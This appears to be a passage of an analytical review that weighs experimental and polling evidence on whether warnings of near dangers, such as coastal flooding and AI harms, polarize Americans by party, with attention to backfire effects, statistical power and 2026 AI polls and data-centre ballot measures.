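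Votes followed a similar pattern. In California in 2010 and Washington State in 2016, exposed areas supported the climate side of a ballot measure more than their usual Democratic vote would predict. Reny and colleagues found the same for Florida's 2016 solar amendment, but that case is doubtful because electricity companies financed the campaign for the amendment and environmental groups opposed it.

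The link between exposure and policy support was strongest among people with close ties to their community. It was only slightly stronger among homeowners than among others. If owners were denying the risk for financial reasons, the link should have been weaker among them, although an owner could want the government to hold back the sea and still insist that his house will keep its value.

These findings are compatible with the experiments because they compare people who live in different places, while the experiments test the effect of seeing a map. Suppose, with invented numbers on a 4-point scale, that people inland rate their personal risk at 2.0 and people on the coast rate theirs at 2.8. A map then lowers the coastal residents' rating to 2.4. They are still more worried than people inland, as Reny and colleagues found, even though the map lowered their rating, as Mildenberger and colleagues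 found.

Experience of flooding may also persuade people in ways that a map can't. In 33 large coastal cities, the average number of floods rose from about one a year in the 1950s and 1960s to nearly six a year in the 2010s. A resident who has driven through salt water doesn't have to trust a scientist or a nonprofit to believe that her streets flood. Her neighbours have driven through it too, so she risks little socially by admitting that the sea is a problem, whatever their politics. This explanation would fit the finding about community ties, though Reny and colleagues didn't test it.

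Repeated exposure to a danger is probably not enough on its own to increase support for climate policy. In the same data, people in places prone to extreme heat were no more supportive than others, even though Phoenix, for example, had 144 days above 100 degrees Fahrenheit in 2020. Reny and colleagues reply that air conditioning makes heat bearable, whereas people have no similar protection from the sea. That is plausible, but they needed this explanation only because the results for heat differed from those for flooding.

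The correlation could also have another cause, since people choose where to live and coastal towns differ from inland ones in many ways that a survey doesn't record. Reny and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole result, a hidden trait would need to be more than twice as strongly linked to exposure as party is. They also found that residents of exposed areas did not hold unusually liberal views on the police or race. People's choice of where to live might even hide part of the effect, since buyers who doubt that the sea is rising should be more willing to live beside it.

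The study's largest gap on polarization concerns party. Reny and colleagues adjusted for party, but the moderators they proposed were financial stake and attachment to place. Exposure could produce the same average increase in support by raising it equally among Republicans and Democrats or almost entirely among Democrats. A survey that followed the same residents for ten years, starting before their streets began to flood, could distinguish these two patterns. It would also show whether flooding had changed residents' minds or they were already worried when they moved there.

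## Large experiments that looked for backfire

Jack Zhou's *Boomerangs versus Javelins* (2016) reported a more sweeping result than the later flood-map findings. In his experiment, Republicans turned further against climate action after reading any of eight messages in favour of it. If Republicans react this way to every message, it hardly matters whether a warning describes a near danger or a distant one. Other researchers have looked for backfire in much larger samples and mostly failed to find it.

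### Eight messages for Republicans

In March 2014, Zhou surveyed a nationally representative sample of 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents, and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups each read a different paragraph that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or preparation for natural disasters, and ended by calling for public action. Half of the paragraphs were attributed to an invented Republican former congressman and half to an invented Democrat. The ninth group, the control, read one sentence asking them to consider climate change as a political issue.

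Compared with the control group, people who read a message were more opposed to government action on climate change, less willing to act themselves and more certain of their opinions. These effects were two to three times as large among the third of the sample with a strong interest in politics, while people with little interest barely reacted.

Identity-protective cognition can explain why political interest mattered, since people who follow politics know best which positions belong to their party. But it also predicts that a Republican speaker should meet less resistance than a Democrat, and Zhou found resistance whoever was speaking. Even a Republican talking about free markets had no positive effect, though both identity protection and solution aversion predict a better result. The call for public action may explain this, if readers took it as a call for regulation. A reader of Zhou's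 article on the website RealClimate objected that he had tested prodding by politicians, not information about the climate. That seems right, so the experiment provides little evidence about how Republicans would react to a plain forecast. It also included no Democrats, so it can't show whether the messages widened the gap between the parties.

Zhou's experiment was small for what it tried to do. If he divided people evenly, each of the nine groups had about 53 members, and he compared all eight messages with the same control group. If no message had any effect, the control group would still have been the friendliest to climate action about one time in nine by chance, and every message would then have seemed to backfire. Eight results in the same direction are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be from eight separate experiments. Among politically interested Republicans, the control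 group would have had only about 18 members. Zhou's results for these Republicans were statistically significant, but with so few people the 95% interval extends about half a standard deviation on either side of the estimate.

His more modest conclusion, that finding the right words seldom wins over the other side, has better support. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Voit and colleagues failed in 2026 to replicate a well-known result on moral framing. In two studies, appeals phrased in terms of conservative values did not bring liberals and conservatives closer on the environment.

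### Fifty-two corrections

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler popularized the term "backfire effect" with a 2010 paper on political misperceptions. In one of their experiments, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same reaction in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections to misleading statements by politicians from both parties on 52 issues, choosing polarized ones where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that produced it.

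Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. The gap between liberals and conservatives is one issue out of 52. Whether the politician shared their ideology made a difference to how people responded, but not a large one.

Poynter (2016) reports on an earlier version of the research, in which Wood and Porter had tested 36 topics on 8,100 people and only the correction about Iraqi weapons made beliefs less accurate. The effect disappeared when they simplified the wording. Even if corrections had no effect, 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one significant result in the wrong direction, so this one result is weak evidence that corrections backfire.

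Wood and Porter measured beliefs about facts, whereas Zhou measured support for action, so their results don't directly contradict his. A Republican can accept that a politician misquoted a crime figure without changing his mind about any law. Wood and Porter's results therefore give some reason to expect people to believe a credible warning, but less reason to expect them to support what the speaker wants done about it.

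Guess and Coppock looked for backfire in opinions on policy as well. In three survey experiments, they gave people information about gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty, including information that went against their existing views, and found no evidence of backlash. Coppock has since argued in a book that the usual result is parallel updating, in which supporters and opponents of a policy both move a little in the direction of the evidence.

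That result counts against theories of motivated reasoning, which predict that evidence should move people less when it threatens their group. Those theories could still be right about a few subjects on which beliefs have come to signal group membership, and climate change is the most likely example.

### Noise that looks like backfire

People don't always give the same answer when they are asked the same question twice. Someone who has barely heard of Marmite, a British yeast spread, might rate the claim that it is mostly meat at 3 out of 10 today and 5 in three weeks, without having learned anything in between. If she read a correction after the first rating, a researcher could mistake this random change for backfire.

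Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested how far this explains reported cases. In two experiments, 388 and 532 Americans rated 21 false claims, including the one about Marmite, and rated them again three weeks later. About half read a correction after each first rating. The rest read none, so the researchers could measure how much answers to each claim changed without a correction.

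No claim backfired more often with a correction than without one. Claims that people rated inconsistently seemed to backfire most. The correlation between the reliability of a claim's ratings and backfire was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Neither how important people thought a claim was nor how strongly they had believed it predicted backfire, though both should have if people were defending their worldview.

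The same research group had earlier reviewed 31 studies containing 72 measures of belief. Half of the measures relied on a single question, and these accounted for 81% of the reported backfires, more than four times as many as measures that combined several questions. The Florida flood-map result also came from single questions. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a study that had found backfire from vaccine messages, but used several questions for each outcome, and the effect did not reappear.

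Unreliable answers can't explain every case in the same way. When researchers randomly assign people to see a message or no message, random changes in their answers affect both groups alike and should cancel out on average. But these changes make a small group's average less stable, so large differences in either direction occur more often by chance. If journals and reporters prefer surprising results, the chance backfires become famous.

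Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study of a climate message, raises this possibility along with measurement error. It found a hint of backfire among left-wing participants, who became less inclined to act for the environment, whereas identity protection would have predicted backfire on the right.

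Backfire may still happen when people distrust the speaker. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment in which some participants had reason to distrust the source of a correction. When they answered in their own words, a correction presented on its own made them rely more on the false claim. One participant decided that a sports arena probably had caused a government deficit because "they" said it had not. Florida Republicans who distrusted the flood maps may have reasoned the same way. But answers on rating scales in the same experiment showed no backfire, so the result may depend as much on how people answer as on what they read.

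### Why small studies mislead

Detecting a difference between two parties' reactions takes far more people than detecting an average effect. Suppose that half of N people read a warning and half don't, and that each half contains equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. If we measure everything in standard deviations of people's answers, the standard errors are:

Average effect: 2/√N

Interaction with party: 4/√N

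Detecting an interaction, here a difference between the effects in two parties, takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Each party makes up half the sample, so the standard error of the effect within it is √2 times that of the average effect. Subtracting one party's effect from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again, making it twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

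For an 80% chance of statistical significance, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives the following sample sizes.

| True size, in standard deviations | People needed for an average effect | People needed for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 0.1 | 3,140 | 12,540 |

Hart and Nisbet's comparison between local farmers and no story had about 160 participants. If 80 people read a warning and 80 don't, the interaction has a standard error of 0.32, so it must be about 0.9 standard deviations to be reliably detectable. An interaction that large would mean, for example, that the warning raised worry by 0.45 standard deviations among Democrats and lowered it by the same amount among Republicans. A study of 160 people can therefore reliably detect polarization only when it is so extreme that the warning has probably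 lowered worry in one party.

Most real differences are likely to be much smaller. Suppose a warning raises worry by 0.3 standard deviations in one party and 0.1 in the other, so the true difference between the parties is 0.2. A study of 160 people then has about a 10% chance of a significant result. Its estimate has to exceed 0.62, three times the true difference, to be significant. In about one in twenty of those significant results, the party that responded more would appear to have responded less.

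The calculation also limits what we can conclude when a study finds no interaction. If the parties seem to react similarly in a sample of a few hundred people, they might be updating in parallel, or one might be reacting twice as strongly as the other, and we couldn't tell which. Strong evidence for parallel updating requires very large samples or many experiments combined.

### A tournament in 63 countries

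*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of a proximity message so far. The study was a megastudy, a single experiment that compares many messages, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants received one of 11 interventions proposed by behavioural scientists or, in the control condition, a passage from *Great Expectations*. Each condition had an average of nearly 5,000 people.

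One of the interventions aimed to make climate change feel closer. Participants read about two recent disasters in their region. Americans, for instance, read about the 2021 heat wave in North America and hurricanes Harvey and Irma. All participants then ticked the parts of their lives that they thought climate change affected, and learned that the correct answer was all of them. Finally, they wrote a few sentences about how climate change would affect them, their families and their communities, imagining the effects happening that day.

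Presenting climate change as near raised belief in it by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than any other intervention. There is a 94% chance that the true effect lies between 1.6 and 2.9 points. Writing a letter for a child to read as an adult raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. No intervention increased the number of trees people planted by doing a tedious number-sorting task, and presenting climate change as near reduced it.

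Part of the fall in tree planting may reflect tiredness, since the interventions that reduced it were also the longest. After the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, but the one about nearness did not. The researchers suggest that vivid consequences may have made planting a tree seem futile. A reader who feels this way still believes in the danger, so the result is not evidence of backfire on belief.

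In the article, Vlasceanu and colleagues compared people by how strongly they had believed in climate change beforehand, as estimated by a statistical model, rather than by ideology. The intervention about nearness raised belief even among people who started below 35 out of 100, and was most effective among people who were uncertain. Strong believers changed less, partly because they had little room to move up the scale. The intervention therefore probably brought the beliefs of sceptics and believers slightly closer together.

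The intervention raised policy support among people with moderate to high initial belief but hardly changed it among sceptics. The same intervention can therefore narrow the gap over whether a danger exists and widen the gap over what to do about it, without backfiring on either. Solution aversion would predict this, since a sceptic can become more convinced that the problem is real and still dislike carbon taxes. But the message also affects policy support less directly than belief, so a weak effect among sceptics may have been too small to detect.

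A different message, meant to frighten people, reduced support for climate policy among those with low to moderate initial belief. It described climate change as faster and more catastrophic than scientists had expected, with terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime. It also presented the danger as near in time, but it was much gloomier than the intervention about regional disasters and gave readers nothing to do. The contrast suggests that dread is more likely than nearness to drive sceptics away, though the two interventions differed in too many ways to be sure.

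Another reason the megastudy can't isolate the effect of nearness is that its text about regional disasters began with the statement that humans are without doubt the main driver of climate change. One of the four belief questions was whether human activities cause it, so some of the 2.3 points could come from people repeating what they had just read. The megastudy also had no group that read about equally severe disasters on another continent, so we don't know whether that would have worked as well.

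The researchers also built a web tool that shows results for any subgroup, including by political ideology. They mention that an intervention about one's future self raised policy support by 18% among highly educated American conservatives. The megastudy had about 7,900 Americans, or 660 per condition. If one in ten was a highly educated conservative, the 18% comes from comparing about 66 people with another 66, and it is the best result from 11 such comparisons. Narrow subgroups can be small even in a study of nearly 60,000 people, and Vlasceanu and colleagues advise users to consider the sample size.

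Later tournaments have not settled whether warnings that a danger is near backfire. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that giving people feedback about their own carbon footprint failed to change their behaviour. Such feedback makes the problem personal, but it shows people their contribution to climate change rather than the danger they face. In a more encouraging field experiment, described by Rode and Ditto, television advertisements about local climate effects increased belief in global warming and concern about it in a conservative region, where backfire should have been easy to find.

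### Writing oneself into the danger

A message about the reader's region is the same for everyone who lives there. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Yubo Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more personal approach, a system that uses a language model to help people write a story about their own lives after a policy has failed. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The system then writes an opening scene and, as they continue the story, suggests phrases that they can accept or ignore.

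The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. Those who used the system on this topic wrote about needing a medical specialist and finding that the next appointment was 14 months away because the hospital had lost a federal grant for training doctors. The second experiment had 894 participants, and those who used the system on its topic wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that cut off navigation, card payments and phones. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

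The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | +0.10 | +0.67 |

Writing about the danger made it feel closer by almost the same amount on both topics, but changed attitudes much more on satellites. The 0.10 for science funding was not statistically significant, but it is still a better estimate of the writing's effect than the 0.16, because readers of the expert's story ended up very slightly less supportive of science funding than people who wrote about celebrities or colours.

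Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites, which they describe as a less polarizing subject. They suspect that people had more settled opinions about science funding. American news outlets had mentioned science funding about 30 times as often as satellites over the previous two years, and ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes toward it in the comparison groups, against 0.7% for satellites. The writing also changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the topic. On science funding, compared with the expert's story, it had an effect of 0.32 standard deviations among people less familiar with the topic and no effect among the rest.

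The questions may explain some of the contrast. The first experiment measured attitudes with only two. One was about how much American science had benefited people like the participant over the past decade. Answers to it didn't change, but imagining a future delay gives people little reason to reconsider past benefits. The other was about what share of federal spending should go to medical research, and answers varied very widely. The satellite experiment used seven questions about importance, spending and voting, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the first experiment had failed to change attitudes or had measured the wrong ones.

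The experiments provide only weak evidence about political division. The researchers recruited set proportions of Democrats, Republicans and independents but did not analyse the effects by party. They included ideology among at least 13 traits in an exploratory analysis of who reacted differently, and it made no significant difference to the effect on attitudes in either experiment. The four estimates of this difference ranged from −0.06 to +0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation of conservatism. If anything, most pointed to a larger effect on conservatives.

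That is fairly reassuring for satellites, where the average effect compared with unrelated writing was 0.67. Even at the least favourable end of the interval for ideology, the effect on a typical conservative would be more than 0.4. For science funding, the average effect was only 0.10, and the interval includes anything from a small backfire among conservatives to an effect three times the average. Each comparison involved roughly 600 people or slightly more, which by the calculation above is enough to detect a difference in effect of about 0.45 standard deviations between two equal halves of the sample. That is more than four times the average effect on science funding.

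Most people had no firm opinion about satellite security, just as most had none about nanotechnology in 2006. Kahan's balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology led people with different values to different conclusions, but the satellite stories, about a failed card payment, seem to have moved liberals and conservatives alike. A likely reason is that the nanotechnology text described both benefits and risks, so readers could choose which to emphasise, while the satellite stories described only a danger. The stories also had no obvious villain and no unwelcome remedy, since few people object to protecting satellites. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues did not use Kahan's two worldview scales, which divided people more clearly than party did in his experiment.

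Among people with unfavourable views of AI, writing with the system still made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story did. Neither danger came from AI, so this shows only that such people will accept a language model's help with a story.

Several participants thought a 14-month wait was unrealistic, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Of the people who gave a substantive complaint about the satellite exercise, 37% found the scenario implausible. Attitudes still changed a lot on average, but the experiment had no milder version of the attack, so we don't know whether a less dramatic story would have persuaded more people.

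## How concern about AI divides by party

Identity protection can turn people against a warning only if they see it as belonging to the other side. Most Americans know which party worries more about climate change, but probably few could say where their party stands on satellite security. AI falls somewhere between the two, depending on the poll question. In polls since 2025, the gap between Democrats and Republicans has ranged from 1 percentage point, on whether AI is a risk to society, to 65 points, on whether Kamala Harris would have handled its regulation better than Donald Trump.

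### How the parties came level

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. At first, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats. By June 2025, the parties were about equally concerned, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

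By 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI, but their levels of concern had been moving in opposite directions. Concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while concern among Republicans fell by 9 points after 2023. Opposing trends produce similar figures when they cross, so the 2025 results gave no assurance that the parties would remain equally concerned.

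The change of president may explain part of this, since Republicans became less concerned between a survey under Joe Biden and one under Trump. But 15 points of the 20-point rise in concern among Democrats had come by 2023, while Biden was still president. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause of that early rise.

Other surveys from 2025 also found little division. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults that October. They found that 85% of Democrats, 84% of Republicans and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, and the parties were almost as close in the share who chose one of the two strongest answers. The report's summary suggests that Republicans were 10 points more likely than Democrats to see benefits, but its table shows about 76% for both parties. In data from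 the same month, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

At first, Democrats and Republicans held similar views even on extinction. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) describes a YouGov poll in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

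### Wider gaps in 2026

Most polls from 2026 found larger differences between the parties. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In late September, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll on how serious the risks are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the smallest gap when it asked about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

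| Answer | Source and month | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
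| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The two Quinnipiac rows come from one question. Most people in both parties are concerned, but Democrats are much more likely to be very concerned, so a journalist could use the same data to report either agreement or division. If we score the four answers from 1 to 4, Democrats average about 3.3 and Republicans about 3.0. As a share of the scale's length, that gap is about a third of the one between Democratic and Republican homeowners in Florida on whether climate change makes storms more extreme.

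The gap between the parties over the pace of AI may have grown during 2026. Around 1 June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In late July, the gap was 12 points (68% and 56%) on a similar YouGov question, and two months later it was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll in the table (76% and 54%). The trend is uncertain because the change between the two YouGov polls is small enough to be chance, and AP-NORC is a different pollster that worded its question differently.

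Evidence of change is clearer for concern about extinction. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Liberals went from 3 points below conservatives to 17 points above them.

This resembles the invented case in which a message raises worry in one group and leaves the other unchanged. But we can't attribute this pattern to the warnings, because there is no comparison group that heard none. Conservatives might have become more worried without the warnings, or less. We can say only that conservatives were not noticeably less worried after three years of public alarm about AI than before.

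### Jobs in general and one's own job

Worry about one's own job is a way to test whether people divide less by party when a danger is personal. The flood-map surveys gave some reason to expect that they do, since Florida's Republicans and Democrats barely differed on whether their own homes were susceptible to rising seas. Two AI polls from early 2026 had opposite results.

| Source | AI will hurt jobs in general | Worried about own job |
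|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Democrats 78%, Republicans 61% | Democrats 24%, Republicans 26% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Democrats 66%, Republicans 50% | Democrats 50%, Republicans 32% |

The figures on people's own jobs cover only employed people. The Annenberg figures come from *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on its February and March survey. That survey asked about jobs in general, a few months after people were asked about their own jobs.

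The party gap disappears in Quinnipiac's data when people are asked about themselves, but stays about the same in Annenberg's. Chance probably doesn't explain all of this difference between the polls. If Quinnipiac reached about 230 employed people from each party, the 95% interval for its gap runs from Republicans being 12 points more worried to Democrats being 8 points more worried. Annenberg's interval runs from about 9 to 27 points, with Democrats more worried throughout.

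Quinnipiac asked whether AI might make a person's job obsolete, while Annenberg also asked about reduced hours, a milder and more likely harm. Annenberg also counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, independents were more worried about their jobs than either party, at 34%. If many of them lean Democratic, counting them as Democrats would open a gap. In the Axios Harris poll, whose result falls between the other two, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages (The Washington Times, 2026). Together, these polls don't show whether making AI's effect on work personal will bring the parties together or push them apart.

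### Companies and regulators

The Axios Harris poll mainly measures the reputation of well-known companies. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans' scores for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also rose relative to Democrats' scores.

In a poll reported by the Washington Times, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. The newspaper therefore overstates the division when it writes that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies. An opinion of a company is also different from a belief about danger, since someone can admire Nvidia as a business and still think its chips will help put them out of work.

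Trust in the government to regulate AI divides people for a different reason. In the Pew survey of March 2025 that Anderson and Bishop describe, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Only the regulator differed between the two questions, so the answers probably depend mostly on how people feel about the regulator. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes a similar pattern, with most Democrats and independents doubtful and Republicans divided.

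The partisan gap is much wider when a question names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Harris would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In the same survey, the parties differed by only 7 points on whether AI's effect on the country will be negative. A warning about AI that mentions either politician therefore risks making people respond based on their views of Trump.

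### Mixed signals from the parties

A party cue is a signal from leaders or media about which position a party holds. Since 2025, the strongest cue on AI has come from the Trump administration. The Washington Times describes the administration's policy as deregulating, building more infrastructure, competing with other countries and reversing earlier federal oversight. A Republican voter could reasonably conclude that rapid AI development is one of their party's goals and that people who want to slow it down are opponents.

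Other cues point the other way. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after the company refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Republican senators such as Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley have called for stricter rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision in Trump's budget bill that was meant to restrict state AI laws.

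Democrats have been divided too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for the largest AI models in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. By the midterm campaign, critics in the party were louder. After the elections, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

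Opinion of Anthropic is a rough test of how closely voters follow such cues. Its score in the Axios Harris poll differed by only 1 point between the parties after the president's order, which should have lost it favour among Republicans if they took their opinions of AI companies straight from him. The company first appeared in the poll in 2026, so there is no earlier gap for comparison. Most people may not have heard of the dispute, or the order may have removed an advantage among Republicans that OpenAI kept.

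Voters also disagree about which party would handle AI better, and poll results change with the answers offered. In April 2026, Fox News found 51% of registered voters choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found independents siding with Democrats on AI. When AP-NORC let people reject both parties, 39% did, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

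Polls on climate change would hardly give such mixed results. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, concluded from the early 2026 survey that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". The September polls suggest that some people have since stopped waiting, at least on how serious the risks are. Pollsters could check whether views on AI are becoming a sign of party identity by comparing Republicans who follow politics closely with those who don't. If cues from party leaders are driving the change, the gap with Democrats should appear first among Republicans who follow politics closely.

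### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, make AI feel near to local residents even if no communicator presents it that way. Residents can see the building, hear its cooling fans and read their electricity bills.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. They backed restrictions or bans everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box* (Scott, 2026) counts 46 restrictive results in 47 local referendums over the whole year.

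The result clearly held in Republican places. Defiance, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana all approved bans of some kind, and all are in Ohio counties that voted heavily for Trump in 2024. News reports don't sort all 41 places by party, but only one result favoured the industry, so neither Republican nor Democratic places can have generally sided with it unless hardly any of them voted. These were not typical towns, however, since a measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has made a proposal or residents are already angry.

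We also can't tell from a town's result how its Republicans voted. Suppose 60% of a town's voters are Republicans and 40% are Democrats. If 40% of the Republicans and 80% of the Democrats vote for a ban, it passes with 56% of the vote even though most Republicans oppose it.

Polls are a better guide to the parties' views. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 78% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Annenberg asked about new data centres twice in 2026, and 1,241 people answered both times.

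| Oppose new data centres in their area | February–March | June–July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | +12 |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Gap in points | 18 | 15 | −3 |

This is close to parallel updating outside an experiment. Opposition clearly rose a lot in both parties, although the groups are too small to tell whether the gap narrowed or widened by a few points. Republican opposition rose while a Republican president was promoting AI infrastructure. Many Republicans evidently accepted a restriction on business, which individualists in Kahan's theory dislike, when the business was coming to their area.

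The autumn campaign may have changed this by tying opposition to data centres to one party. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate seat, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Democratic candidates up and down the ballot in Texas campaigned on the subject. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat elected governor there, had called for a moratorium. If such campaigns lead voters to see opposition to data centres as a Democratic position, Republican opposition should begin to fall. Annenberg's second survey ended in July, too early to show whether it has.

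### A vote on a building

Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of fear about what AI might do, because the complaints voters report could also apply to an aluminium smelter. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution.

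Among opponents of data centres in Quinnipiac's poll, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Interviewers offered only those reasons, so the poll can't show how many opponents were also motivated by fear of AI itself.

People's opinions of AI seem to have little to do with whether they want a data centre nearby, and Annenberg's data give better evidence of this. In the summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed new data centres nearby. Opposition to data centres also rose by 12 points between the two surveys, while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise.

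A voter also has a practical reason to set aside her party's position when she votes on a data centre. Voting against it may protect her own water supply and electricity bill, and in a small town a few hundred votes can decide the result. But her vote does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because the developer can build in another county and the AI company can train the same model there. Someone who fears extinction could therefore still vote for the data centre so that her town gets the tax revenue.

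Catastrophic risk from AI is not yet a major voting issue. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But in a June poll by The Argument, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, although about a quarter thought it likely to cause extinction. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll for the magazine, worried that it might take a crisis for people to give the subject more weight.

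## Experiments with warnings of near AI harm

Showing how a warning about AI affects its readers takes an experiment, because polls can only track opinion while warnings circulate. Menon and Zhang's survey comes closest to testing the effect of nearness itself, because its forecasts gave different dates for the same danger.

### Three dates for one forecast

Menon and Zhang randomly divided their 2,440 participants into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers, with each group given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, got no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated policies including job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone).

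According to its abstract, UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for any of those three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, readers were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group but no more supportive of the policies. Readers also expected automation to come slightly sooner.

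UC Merced's longer account of the experiment is inconsistent about worry. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The second statement fits the abstract better. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about the next decade than the 2026 forecast did.

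That stronger claim doesn't follow from one date having a significant effect and the other not. Suppose each group had 610 people, and that the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 forecast by 0.09 (invented figures). Only the first effect would be significant, yet the 95% interval for the difference between them would include zero, running from −0.07 to +0.15. It is safer to conclude that the early date worked no better than the late one.

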